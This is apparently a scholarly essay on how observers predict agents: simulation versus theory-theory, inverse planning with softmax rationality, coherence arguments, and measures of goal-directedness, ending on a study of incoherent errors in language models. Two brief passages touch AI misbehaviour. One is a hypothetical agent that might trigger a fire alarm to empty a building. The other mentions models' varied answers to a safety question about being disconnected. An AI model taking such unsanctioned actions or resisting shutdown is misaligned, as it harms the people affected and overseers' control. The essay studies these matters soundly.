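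Her own solution is the claim about abilities. If thinking about thoughts is an extension of thinking about their objects, the two abilities are not separate, however we define a theory. Either way, the two methods still differ in practice for an observer who only wants accurate predictions. An observer who relies on beliefs about minds will make mistakes where those beliefs are false or incomplete, while one who uses their own mind as a model will make mistakes where it differs from the other person's or where they give it the wrong inputs. Psychologists can check which of these mistakes people make.

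### The argument from error

Stich and Nichols used this difference to argue against simulation. They reasoned that if people predict one another by simulation, ignorance about psychology should not make their predictions less accurate, because the observer's own mind will show the same quirks as the other person's. So they looked for effects that reliably influence people's choices but surprise almost everyone.

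The endowment effect is people's tendency to want more money for an object if they already own it. *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation* (Nichols, Stich and Leslie, 1995) describes an experiment on it that Loewenstein and Adler ran with a university class. The students first examined a mug engraved with the school's logo. About half of them, selected at random, then filled in a form that asked them to imagine owning the mug and predict which sums they would accept for it. Shortly afterwards, the experimenter gave every student a mug and let them trade it for cash. In one group, the students who had filled in the form predicted an average price of $3.73, but once they owned the mug they wanted $5.40. Those who had made no prediction wanted $6.46 on average.

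These students were predicting their own choices, so a difference between minds can't explain the error. The pretence was not demanding either, since they had just been looking at the mug. The theory-theory's simple explanation is that everyday knowledge of minds does not include the endowment effect.

An experiment on lottery tickets provides weaker evidence. Langer had reported that people demand more for a ticket they chose than for one that somebody handed them. Nichols and colleagues showed observers a film of one situation or the other, and those who saw the person choose did not predict a higher price. But Kühberger and colleagues failed to reproduce Langer's effect. Nichols and colleagues point out that the effect did occur in their own study, so there was a real difference in price for their observers to predict.

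In *Against simulation*, Saxe (2005) argues that the pattern of the errors matters as much as their existence. She compares them to a mistake about physics. When asked where an inner tube will land after leaving a spiral water slide, many people draw a path that keeps curving. Someone who ran a toy tube down a scale model would also make mistakes, but these would fall evenly on both sides of the right answer. Errors that all go in one direction suggest that people are relying on a false belief.

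Saxe finds such an error in an experiment by Ruffman with four-year-olds. A round dish held red and green beads, and a square dish held only yellow ones. The child and a companion watched a hidden bead go from the round dish into a bag, but only the child knew that it was green. When asked what colour the companion thought it was, the children overwhelmingly answered red, and none said yellow. A child who forgot to set her own knowledge aside would have answered green, and one who simulated the companion correctly would have said that he didn't know. Saxe concludes that young children believe that anyone who doesn't know something must be wrong about it.

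Adults can be too cynical about others as well as too generous. Kruger and Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how their spouse would answer. They tended to take as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but predicted that their spouse would claim more responsibility for the good events and less for the bad. Students who did not know the couples expected even more self-serving answers. Saxe thinks the observers were probably relying on a common belief that people are self-serving, since their errors match it.

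### Were the inputs wrong?

When people simulate another person's mind and predict wrongly, the usual reply is that the simulation worked properly but they used the wrong inputs. Paul Harris argued this in a dispute about belief perseverance. Ross and colleagues had given people a test that supposedly showed they were unusually good or bad at a task, and later explained that the results were bogus, but the participants went on believing them. When Stich and Nichols described this experiment to their students, most predicted the outcome wrongly. Harris objected that the students had heard the whole story at once, so they never formed the first belief as the participants did. Stich and Nichols then presented the story in two stages, as he suggested, and most of a handful of students still got it wrong, though neither of their tests was a controlled study.

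Wrong inputs to the simulation explain some errors well. People often assume that others know what they know, as we would expect if they failed to remove that knowledge before running the simulation. But if simulation theorists can blame the inputs whenever a prediction fails, no experiment could count against their theory. Stich and Nichols therefore want simulation theorists to specify in advance which inputs matter. Saxe adds that they have to explain why the inputs are wrong in one particular direction.

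Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, propose that observers often leave out another person's biases because they are calmer than the person they are observing. One of their examples is Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter told participants to give a learner what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Of the 40 participants, 26 continued to the strongest shock. Milgram described the set-up in detail to 14 psychology students at Yale and asked how many people out of a hundred would go that far. Their estimates ranged from none to three. The students could think it over at leisure, while the participants were under pressure from an authority figure. Fourteen of the participants showed signs of nervous laughter.

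An experiment by Bierbrauer, which Stich and Nichols had already cited, is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Observers watched a word-for-word re-enactment of one participant's obedience, and some also played the participant's part in a vivid re-enactment. They still greatly underestimated how many people would obey. Acting the part may not have put them under the same pressure, but it should have brought them closer to it than reading a description would.

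For the beads, Short and Riggs suggest that the child suppresses the fact that the bead is green to take her companion's point of view. This also stops her from answering green, which leaves only red. Their explanation does not require a false belief about ignorance, but they did not test it. They are less persuasive about the married couples, where they admit that the difference in emotion is harder to spot.

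Other errors are the kind we would expect from simulation. Ross and colleagues asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT". Those who agreed estimated that 60% of their fellow students would agree, while those who refused estimated 27%. We would see this result if each student started from her own decision and adjusted it too little. Some difference would be reasonable anyway, since a person's own choice is evidence of what people like her choose. A theory-theorist could add a rule that other people mostly think as I do, but Short and Riggs consider this a more complicated explanation.

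Heal responds to the argument from error by claiming only that simulation predicts thoughts that follow rationally from other thoughts. Owning a mug does not make it a better mug, so she would not expect a simulation to reproduce the endowment effect. Stich and Nichols object that she has no way of saying in advance what counts as rational. They mention Kahneman and Tversky's story about two travellers who reach the airport half an hour late. Mr Crane's flight left on time, while Mr Tees's was delayed and left five minutes ago. When Kahneman and Tversky told people this story, 96% said Mr Tees would be more upset. They are probably right, but his reaction seems no more rational than the mug owners' prices.

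Stich and Nichols suggest keeping Heal's idea without the appeal to rationality. Perhaps some mental mechanisms respond to pretend beliefs and desires while others respond only to real ones, and experiments would be needed to find out which. They also concede to Heal that an observer's beliefs can interfere with a simulation. An observer who is furious because she thinks someone has erased her computer files may be bad at predicting what a calm person will do. The argument from error therefore doesn't rule out simulation, but it does make it doubtful that people predict one another by simulation alone. Saxe prefers a mixed account, in which beliefs about minds help to set up and constrain the simulation, and Short and Riggs acknowledge that many researchers have come to favour a mixed account of some kind.

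### Agents unlike the observer

People make an anthropomorphic error when they predict a non-human agent's behaviour by assuming human motives, feelings or habits that it lacks. Gordon's account suggests that this can happen because the observer starts from her own outlook and corrects it only where she finds a reason to. She may expect a duck to walk round a puddle until she remembers that ducks like water. That correction comes from what she knows about ducks, and she could not have got it by imagining herself in the duck's place. The less an agent resembles her, the more such corrections she needs and the more she depends on a theory of the agent.

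Someone who predicts an unfamiliar agent by imagining what she would do in its place may not know which differences between them to correct for. She will get an answer whether or not the agent's mind is like hers, so getting one doesn't show that the method works. Suppose she tends to play timidly after losing her queen and expects the same of a chess program. A typical program doesn't get nervous, and it picks its next move from the position on the board. If the best move happens to be a retreat, her prediction will be correct, and she may trust the method more than she should.

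Pretending to have the agent's goal is not enough either. If pretending to own a mug doesn't have the full effect of owning one, even when people are predicting their own behaviour, pretending to have an unfamiliar desire is unlikely to work better. The observer also keeps her own habits when she looks for ways to reach the goal. If she imagines an agent that wants only to empty a building by six o'clock, she will probably think of announcements and polite requests, because those are what she would try, and may not realise that the agent could set off the fire alarm.

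More automatic kinds of simulation face a similar problem. Mirror neurons, which researchers discovered in macaque monkeys, are active both when an animal grasps something and when it sees another do so. Some neuroscientists think these neurons allow people to simulate others without deliberate pretence. *Simulation trouble* objects that such mirroring does not explain how a person can attribute to someone else a state of mind that differs from her own.

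Differences in ability are even harder to correct for. Stich could predict Nichols's sum because he believed that they were about equally good at arithmetic. An observer can adjust for a difference in skill, but mostly when the other agent is less skilled. A chess teacher can predict a beginner's move by ignoring everything more than a move or two ahead, much as we predict Maxi by ignoring what his mother did. The beginner can't see further just by deciding to, so she can't reliably predict the teacher's moves, any more than Yudkowsky could predict Kasparov's. If she could reliably find those moves in the time available, she could play them herself, which is the basic idea behind Vinge's principle that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do in a sufficiently complex domain.

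If Heal is right, an observer can't predict someone's reasoning by simulating it unless she can follow that reasoning herself. For example, an observer who doesn't understand a branch of mathematics can't work out a mathematician's next step by simulating him, however well she knows what he is trying to prove. She may still be able to use her own mind to predict behaviour that doesn't depend on the mathematics, such as when he will want lunch.

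## Predicting from goals on the assumption of rationality

A mathematician wants lunch and knows that the canteen closes at two. An observer can predict that he will leave his office before then, without knowing how his mind works or imagining herself in his place. She only has to assume that he is rational, meaning that he will do what his goal requires given what he knows. Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Daniel Dennett each tried to explain why this assumption can replace knowledge of an agent's inner workings, and when it can't.

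### Simon, Newell and Dennett

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the economist and computer scientist Simon (1996) holds that the behaviour of a system well adapted to its task reflects its goal and its surroundings, and that its inner workings show only at the limits of its adaptation. For example, two route planners that always find the quickest way across town will normally give the same directions, even if they search the map in different ways, so somebody who knows the map can predict them both. But if she asks each for the quickest tour of 200 addresses, one may return a poor route and the other may run out of memory, and she can't predict that without knowing something about the programs.

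Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, traces this idea back to Simon's work in the 1940s and turns it into a way of describing computers. Engineers already describe the same machine at several levels, such as its circuits or its program. Newell adds a level above the program that describes an agent only by its body, goals and knowledge. It leaves out how the agent stores its knowledge or reasons with it. Under this level's one law of behaviour, the principle of rationality, an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals.

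Newell thinks the knowledge level is useful because most of the information it requires lies outside the agent. The agent's knowledge is about its surroundings, which an observer can often see. Its goals are internal, but they tend to be stable, and the observer can infer them from its behaviour or ask.

The principle often fails to single out one action. If several actions lead to the goal, Newell counts them all as acceptable. For an agent with two goals, he adds the rule that it prefers an action that serves both. Further rules, among which Newell mentions expected value, can deal with conflicting goals and uncertain outcomes. But he denies that any set of such rules would always determine what an agent does.

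Newell's example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A king makes a young man choose between two identical doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a woman he must marry. The princess who loves him knows which door is which, and knows that the other woman rivals her in beauty. She signals to him to open one of the doors, and the story ends before he sees what is behind it. An observer who knew everything the princess knew still could not tell which door she chose, because there may be no higher principle that settles the conflict between her goals. Newell concludes that the knowledge level is radically incomplete, meaning that whole ranges of behaviour may be predictable only from the level of the program.

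A decision theorist might reply that the princess's utility function settles her choice. Newell acknowledges that one can credit an agent with a complete set of preferences over every possible situation, but he thinks this gives up on predicting choices from goals. The observer would have written the choice into the preferences instead of deriving it from a goal and some facts about the doors.

The principle also treats the agent as logically omniscient, which Newell accepts as an approximation. The approximation works well for predicting that a man can find the bedroom in his own house, but badly for predicting whether he remembers a telephone number he has just looked up. In everyday life, people correct the principle's predictions using rough facts about thinking, such as that people forget things and reason less under stress.

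Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting a system. Someone taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the system is made of, for instance to predict that an overheated chip will fail. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the system works as its designer intended, and so expects an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven, whatever is inside it. Someone taking the intentional stance works out what the system ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The intentional stance saves a great deal of work but requires a stronger assumption than the design stance. Expecting the alarm clock to ring on time assumes only that it isn't broken, while expecting a chess program to escape from check in the best way assumes that it is designed well enough to find that way.

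The intentional stance is useful when it gives the observer predictions that she could not get as easily by other means. It is useful for a chess program, because tracing its code by hand would take far too long. Dennett points out that we could also describe a lectern as wanting to stay where it is, but this would not help us predict anything new, since we already knew that it would stay there.

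### A rule that allows for mistakes

If a walker takes one step in the wrong direction, a strict version of the principle of rationality would imply that she wasn't going where we thought. Researchers therefore often use a looser version, in which better actions are more likely but none is certain. Let $Q(a,g)$ be the value of action $a$ to an agent whose goal is $g$, taking into account what it can do afterwards. The probability that the agent chooses $a$ is proportional to $e^{\beta Q(a,g)}$, so

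$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a,g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a',g)}},$$

where the sum runs over all the actions open to it.

$\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. When $\beta$ is 0, every action is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the best action becomes almost certain, and if several actions tie for best, they share the probability equally. Between these extremes, large mistakes are rarer than small ones. If $\beta$ is 1, an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The size of $\beta$ can be interpreted only if the units of value are known, because doubling every value has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

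One argument for the exponential form is that it assumes as little as possible beyond what the observer knows. If she knows only how well an agent does on average, many policies would fit, and the exponential rule selects the most random of them. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use this argument to quantify Dennett's test. As they interpret it, we may ascribe goals to a system if doing so helps us predict it.

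In one example, a mouse stands between two places, one of which contains cheese, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. If finding the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the exponential rule fits the mouse best when $\beta$ is about 0.69. The rule then also gives an 80% probability that the mouse moves towards the cheese. A prediction's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. The average score is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for giving each place a probability of 50%, so assuming that the mouse wants cheese improves the score by 0.19. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the improvement is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

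The improvement is zero for an agent that acts at random, and for one whose actions can't affect the outcome. A lectern would also score zero, because it can do only one thing. But a working thermostat would presumably get the highest possible score for a device that can only switch on or off, although anyone who knows its wiring can predict it just as well. The measure compares the intentional stance only with guessing, whereas Dennett also compares it with the other two stances.

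The exponential rule is least realistic in treating mistakes as random. People's mistakes often go in one direction, as when the students underestimated how much they would want for their mugs. A beginner at chess who never considers moving a knight backwards will miss such a move every time, however good it is. The exponential rule would predict that the better the move, the more likely he is to find it.

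### Inferring a goal and predicting the next turn

An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal can use the same rule in reverse. For each goal the agent might have, she asks how likely that goal would make the action she has just seen. This is inverse planning. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each goal:

$$P(g \mid a) \propto P(a \mid g)\,P(g),$$

where $P(g)$ is the probability she gave to the goal beforehand. She multiplies the two numbers for each goal and then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

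Suppose a walker comes to a junction, and the observer thinks she is equally likely to be heading for a café or a library. The value of each turn is minus the number of minutes the journey would take. The café is two minutes away if she turns left and six if she turns right, so the values are −2 and −6. For the library they are −6 and −4. With $\beta = 1$, someone heading for the café turns left with probability

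$$\frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2}+e^{-6}} \approx 0.98,$$

and someone heading for the library does so with probability 0.12. The walker turns left. The probability that she is going to the café is now 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12), or about 0.89.

The observer can now predict the next turn. Say the walker reaches another junction after a minute. A right turn would get her to the café in one more minute and a left turn in four, while the library is seven minutes away to the right and five to the left. By the exponential rule, she turns right with probability 0.95 if she wants the café and 0.12 if she wants the library. The observer weights each figure by the probability of the goal:

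$$0.95 \times 0.89 + 0.12 \times 0.11 \approx 0.86.$$

If she had not seen the first turn and still thought the two goals equally likely, she would have put the probability of a right turn at only 54%. If the walker unexpectedly turns left again, her probability that the café is the goal drops from 89% to 31%.

How much the observer learns from a turn depends on $\beta$. If she thought the walker was very erratic and set $\beta$ to 0.1, the first left turn would raise the probability of the café only from 50% to 57%. If she assumed perfect rationality, the first left turn would rule out the library and the second would rule out the café, leaving no possible goal.

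Her predictions also depend on how she lists the options. Suppose the left-hand street at the first junction has a pavement on each side, and she counts these as two actions with the same value. The predicted probability that somebody heading for the library goes left then rises from 12% to 21%, although the walker hasn't changed.

### Experiments with mazes

People seem to expect efficient behaviour from a very early age. In experiments by Gergely, Csibra and others, infants between six and twelve months old watched simple shapes move around obstacles. Given any two of the surroundings, the action and the goal, they could infer the third.

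*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether adults' judgements match the results of inverse planning. Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze of squares. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien that could not pass through walls. The models gave each step a penalty that depended on its length, so a rational alien would take the shortest path.

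The researchers compared four models. In the simplest, the alien had one fixed goal. In the second, its goal could change along the way, and in the third, it could visit an intermediate place, or subgoal, before its final goal. The fourth was a rule of thumb based only on the alien's last move, in which its goal was whatever lay in that direction.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 clips that each stopped partway along an alien's path, and rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked places. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. If the alien walked round the end of the wall, participants thought it less likely to be heading for a place it could have reached sooner through the gap. At a point where its latest moves fitted two destinations equally well, they rated the one that explained the longer route almost twice as likely as the other. The rule of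 thumb didn't predict this difference because it left out the earlier part of the path.

The second experiment also had 16 participants, who saw a longer path and then judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point on it. Their judgments varied along the path, which a model with a single fixed goal could not reproduce.

The third experiment came closest to testing prediction. Its 23 participants watched up to four journeys by the same alien to the same place, then rated which of two routes it was more likely to take from a new starting point. One route was direct, and the other made a detour through a place that the alien might have been visiting on purpose. Participants expected the detour if the alien had gone well out of its way to pass through that place, especially if it had done so from several starting points. They did not expect the detour if the earlier paths had bent only to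 get around a wall.

The table gives the average correlation between each model and the participants' ratings. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

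The best model in each experiment fits very closely, but no model is best in all three. Baker and colleagues also calculated how well each model explained the paths themselves, and in every experiment the model that explained them best also matched the participants best. They suggest that people choose the type of goal that best explains what they have seen. This flexibility is a risk, because an observer who can add any number of subgoals can explain any path. Inverse planning limits this by giving complicated goals a lower initial probability, so a subgoal has to explain a good deal of the path before it becomes likely.

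In the first experiment, the rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model. It made most of its mistakes on a few clips designed to expose them. When somebody is walking straight towards something, their last step is usually enough to tell where they are going.

These experiments tested whether people reason like the models, not whether people or the models predict correctly. The researchers drew the paths themselves, so there was no real alien that could have taken an unexpected route. The participants also knew from the start that the dot was an intelligent agent with a goal, which an observer outside the laboratory may have to find out.

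Predicting from a goal, unlike predicting from habit, still works when the surroundings change. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) applied an earlier version of the model to a similar simple world, where it could predict how an agent would act in a new situation or after its constraints had changed. If somebody blocks the street to the café, a record of the walker's past turns no longer helps much, but an observer who knows where she is going can work out the next quickest way.

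### Agents with mistaken beliefs

The models in the maze experiments assumed that the aliens could see the whole maze, so the observer could plan with the true map. To predict Levine's pizza drone, the observer would have to plan with the drone's faulty map instead.

An observer who knows an agent's goal can sometimes work out its beliefs from its choices. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that does this for a large class of decisions. In a simple case, an agent that wants to cure a patient chooses between two treatments. A hidden factor determines which treatment works, and the observer can control how often that factor is present. She gradually raises its probability and notes when the agent switches treatments. At that point, the agent must consider both equally good.

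Suppose treatment A can work only if the factor is present and treatment B only if it is absent, and the agent switches from B to A when the probability of the factor reaches 60%. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the cure rates the agent expects when each treatment suits the patient. At the switching point the agent expects both treatments to be equally likely to work, so $0.6\,p_A = 0.4\,p_B$, and $p_B$ must be 1.5 times $p_A$. By finding many such switching points, the observer can recover all the agent's beliefs about the causes relevant to its goal, except in some unusual cases.

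The recovery is exact only if the agent always makes the best choice for its goal. If its choices are sometimes slightly worse than the best, the recovered picture will contain small errors. In a follow-up, Richens, Everitt and Abel study agents that can pursue long chains of subgoals. The longer the chains an agent can handle, the more accurately an observer can extract its predictions about the world from its policy. The error shrinks with the square root of the chain's length, so making the chains four times as long roughly halves it.

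These results extend inverse planning from goals to beliefs, but they require much more than watching somebody walk down a street. The observer must be able to change the agent's surroundings in many ways and see how it would respond each time. She must also already know the agent's goal, because many combinations of goals and beliefs can produce the same behaviour.

### The observer's own planning

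In the café example, the observer already had the value of every turn, but normally she would have to work these values out. To know that the café is two minutes away on the left, she has to find the quickest route there, which is the same problem the walker has to solve. She also has to find the quickest route to the library, even if the walker never thought of going there.

Baker and colleagues computed the values in their mazes with dynamic programming, which works out the best course of action from every position. In the third experiment, the goal and the subgoal could each be any square on a 17 by 8 grid, which allows up to about 18,000 combinations. Partly for this reason, they describe inverse planning as significantly harder than planning. They also note that finding the best plan is intractable in general when an agent cannot see the full state of its surroundings, so an observer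 of such an agent would have to approximate.

This form of understanding therefore involves simulating a rational planner rather than the agent itself. Newell describes an observer who adopts the agent's goals, looks at their common surroundings and works out what she herself would do, without doing it. He calls simulation "a central mechanism" of prediction at the knowledge level. Baker and colleagues say that their models are compatible with both the theory-theory of everyday psychology, on which the observer applies a theory of rational action, and the simulation theory, on which she runs her own planning in reverse.

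Simulating a rational planner can give very different results from running a copy of the agent. A copy of Mr. G would repeat his particular mistakes, while a planner with a moderate $\beta$ makes random ones. But the copy would be no use for predicting anyone else. The planner works for any agent that is reasonably good at pursuing its goal, provided the observer can calculate the values correctly.

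This is easy for a walk to the café, but she may be unable to do it for a chess game. Suppose Kasparov can either make a quiet move or sacrifice his queen, and the observer calculates that the sacrifice is worth three units less. With $\beta = 1$, she gives it a probability of about 5%. She knows that Kasparov is an excellent player, so she raises $\beta$ to 3, and the probability falls to about 1 in 8,000. If the sacrifice actually wins the game, Kasparov will probably play it. Treating him as more rational has then made her prediction worse, because $\beta$ measures how reliably he picks the move that she considers best. She can therefore represent a player weaker than herself by lowering $\beta$, but she can't represent a stronger one with any value of $\beta$.

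When Kasparov does sacrifice his queen, inverse planning may lead her further astray. If she treats her own values as correct, she has to conclude that he made a mistake or did not want to win. Something similar happened in the first maze experiment. The model with changing goals fitted people's judgements best when $\beta$ was 2. The model with one fixed goal had to treat every change of direction as noise, so it fitted best when $\beta$ was only 0.5. The observer could avoid her mistake by allowing that Kasparov may have seen something she missed, but she still wouldn't know what he was going to play next.

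## When a goal does not settle behaviour

Even an observer who can plan as well as the agent may be unable to predict its behaviour from its goal. The goal she attributes to it may fit anything it could do. The agent may act so inconsistently that she can't predict it well from any goal. It may have biases that she mistakes for preferences, or beliefs she doesn't know about.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

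A trader who owns an apple pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. His preferences seem to run in a circle, so no utility function over the three foods alone can represent them. But a utility function may also depend on the time. The trader may prefer a banana to an apple at one o'clock, a carrot to a banana at two, and an apple to a carrot at three, in which case every swap got him what he wanted.

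We can do the same for any agent by writing a utility function that gives 1 to the exact series of actions the agent takes and 0 to every other series. The agent maximises this function whatever it does, even if it chooses its actions by rolling dice. So the claim that an agent maximises some utility function rules out no behaviour. An observer could write down the trader's utility function only after seeing his swaps, and she can't use it to predict what he will do at four o'clock.

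An observer can predict behaviour from a goal only if she restricts the goals she considers. If she assumes that the trader's tastes stay the same all afternoon, his first two swaps imply that he prefers carrots to apples, so she can predict, wrongly in this case, that he will refuse the third. In the maze experiments, Baker and colleagues considered only goals of reaching particular places, which is why their models could predict a route.

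### The coherence argument

Some writers think we can know in advance that very capable agents will maximise expected utility, whatever their design. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* opens by asking why maximising expected utility should be the best way to make decisions in all circumstances, and why an artificial intelligence would care that academics favour it. The usual answer is the coherence argument, which Omohundro sketched in 2008 and Yudkowsky later developed.

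If the trader's tastes stay the same, he has paid three pennies to end up where he started, and somebody could repeat the trades until he has no money left. Philosophers call this a money pump. There are similar arguments for most of the assumptions behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. An agent that violates one of them will accept a series of trades that leaves it certainly worse off. On this view, developers will work hard to make their systems competent and will abandon the ones that waste resources, so the most capable agents should satisfy all the assumptions and, by the theorem, act as if they were maximising expected utility.

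One gap in the argument is that it assumes preferences do not jump abruptly when probabilities change slightly, but nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate this assumption. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a one in a thousand chance of some disaster, and still pay the full penny if the chance were one in a trillion. This may be unwise, but it is not a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets a real reduction in risk for its money. An agent that considered some outcome infinitely bad could behave like this. We could drop the assumption and use a weaker theorem, but then we could predict even less about what the agent will do.

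Capable agents would also probably not go to the trouble of becoming immune to money pumps. Suppose a company's board has three members. Alice prefers plan Z to X and X to Y, Bob prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and Carol prefers Y to Z and Z to X. Each member's preferences are consistent, but by majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many companies still decide by vote despite fierce competition, presumably because circular preferences rarely cost them much or because voting has other advantages.

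A money pump hurts an agent only if somebody knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. Real swindlers more often lie, and a lie can cheat a perfect maximiser of expected utility too. Becoming fully consistent also takes effort that could have gone into other skills, and calculating the best action from a detailed description of the world can take impossibly long. An agent with circular preferences might even have a reason to keep them, because if it built a consistent successor, it would have to leave out one of those preferences, and the successor might then spend money on things the original didn't want. Competition probably pushes capable agents towards consistency in situations that they often face or that others could exploit, but a general guarantee of consistency seems unlikely.

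Even if the argument worked, its conclusion would rule out no behaviour without some restriction on the agent's goals. Calling the trader's swaps a loss assumes that he values money and that his tastes don't depend on the time. An observer might get the restriction from how the developers trained the agent, or by assuming that simple utility functions are more likely than complicated ones. But she would then be predicting the agent's behaviour mainly from what she knows about its goals, and the theorem would add fairly little.

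### Measuring whether a system has a goal

Once an observer has settled on a set of possible goals, she can test whether any of them helps her predict the system. The measure that MacDermott and colleagues applied to the mouse and the cheese also works for an agent that makes many decisions. Let $\pi_\beta$ be the policy that the exponential choice rule predicts for an agent with utility function $U$ and reliability $\beta$. If the agent makes $n$ decisions and has $k$ options each time, its score is

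$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\right)\right].$$

As with the mouse's single choice, the score is the improvement over guessing, but summed over all the decisions. $\beta$ takes the value that best predicts the agent. It can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. If the observer doesn't know the goal, she calculates the score for every utility function in her set and takes the highest score.

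She can avoid the emptiness problem by limiting the set to utility functions that depend only on certain results, such as where the mouse ends up. If she allowed utility functions that depend on the mouse's own moves, every mouse that never acts at random would get the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues note that, for this reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would not be very informative.

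They also prove that an observer doesn't have to wait for distant results. If an agent can affect a later result only through some intermediate state, its goal-directedness score must be at least as high for the intermediate state as for the result. For example, if a squirrel can affect what it eats in January only through the number of nuts it has buried by November, a squirrel that is strongly goal-directed towards its January meals will also look strongly goal-directed towards that number of nuts.

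The researchers tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a target without falling off a cliff, while the wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As they replaced more of a good policy's moves with random ones, the score fell towards zero. They then kept the agent's policy optimal but made the task easier by enlarging the target. The score for the true goal fell again, because many more policies could now reach the target, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to.

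But when a neural network searched for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest part of the target, so it looked like an agent that wanted only that part. An observer who attributed this narrower goal to it would predict its usual path correctly. But if somebody walled off the nearest squares, she would wrongly expect it to ignore the rest of the target.

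MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations the agent gets into, and that a goal which predicts well there may merely be correlated with the agent's real goal. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so end up in different situations.

### Criticisms of behavioural and internal measures

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In some of their counterexamples, the agent can't affect whether it reaches its goal. In a grid with no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese behaves just like one wandering. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, we can't tell whether it was trying to get there. An agent would normally score zero for goal-directedness in both cases, and Rajcic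 and Søgaard object that this confuses having a goal with being able to reach it.

Zero seems to be the right score for an observer who wants predictions, since knowing the goal would not improve her forecast. MacDermott and colleagues also describe the score as a measure of evidence, and point out that an agent may have a goal even if evidence for it is lacking. Everitt and others propose another way to separate goals from abilities. They first test what an agent can do, then compare its behaviour with the best that an agent with those abilities could achieve.

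A more serious objection is that an agent's behaviour may not show how specific its goal is. A mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or anything to eat. It may want to eat the cheese now or hide it for later. All these goals predict the same run, but they predict different behaviour if somebody replaces the cheese with a nut or moves it to another grid. An observer can test these situations, but she can never rule out every alternative, because she can always add a condition to the goal that makes no difference in any situation she has tested.

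The measure also assumes that nothing else in the agent's surroundings makes decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one sees the other walk away from it, she must work out whether her rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Her best move depends on how the rival reasons, and the rival may be reasoning about her. Methods for solving such problems exist, but the work they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

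Another approach is to look for a goal inside the agent. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to recognise goal-directed systems from their internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard object that two systems may pursue the same goal by completely different mechanisms, so a classifier that works for one may fail for the other. A goal may also lie partly outside the agent. A mouse searching for something yellow may always end up with the cheese without representing cheese internally.

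To test the idea, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks. This conclusion seems too strong. They looked at the networks' weights instead of their activity, and researchers have already found plans in the activity of agents that play Sokoban. Sorting data points is also hardly a goal in the sense that matters for predicting an agent. Still, the experiment suggests that full access to a network is not enough to work out what it is for.

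Rajcic and Søgaard recommend putting agents in realistic simulations and observing their behaviour, without trying to identify their goals first. This has the difficulties of prediction by simulation, and they admit that people may later use the agents in ways nobody simulated. They are also willing to accept measures of goal-directedness as useful heuristics. A useful heuristic may be all an observer needs, because on Dennett's view attributing a goal only has to lead to good predictions.

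### Wrong goals and inconsistent errors

An AI system that fails at its task may be consistently pursuing a different goal, or it may just be erratic. An observer can predict later failures of the first kind by identifying the goal, but no goal will help her much with the second. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) investigates which kind is more common in large language models.

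They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, its error is all bias. If it picks a different answer each time, much of its error is variance. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if all its mistakes are inconsistent.

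One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, software repair, and AI safety questions. It counted two different software repairs as the same result if the repaired programs passed the same tests. On one safety question, about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time.

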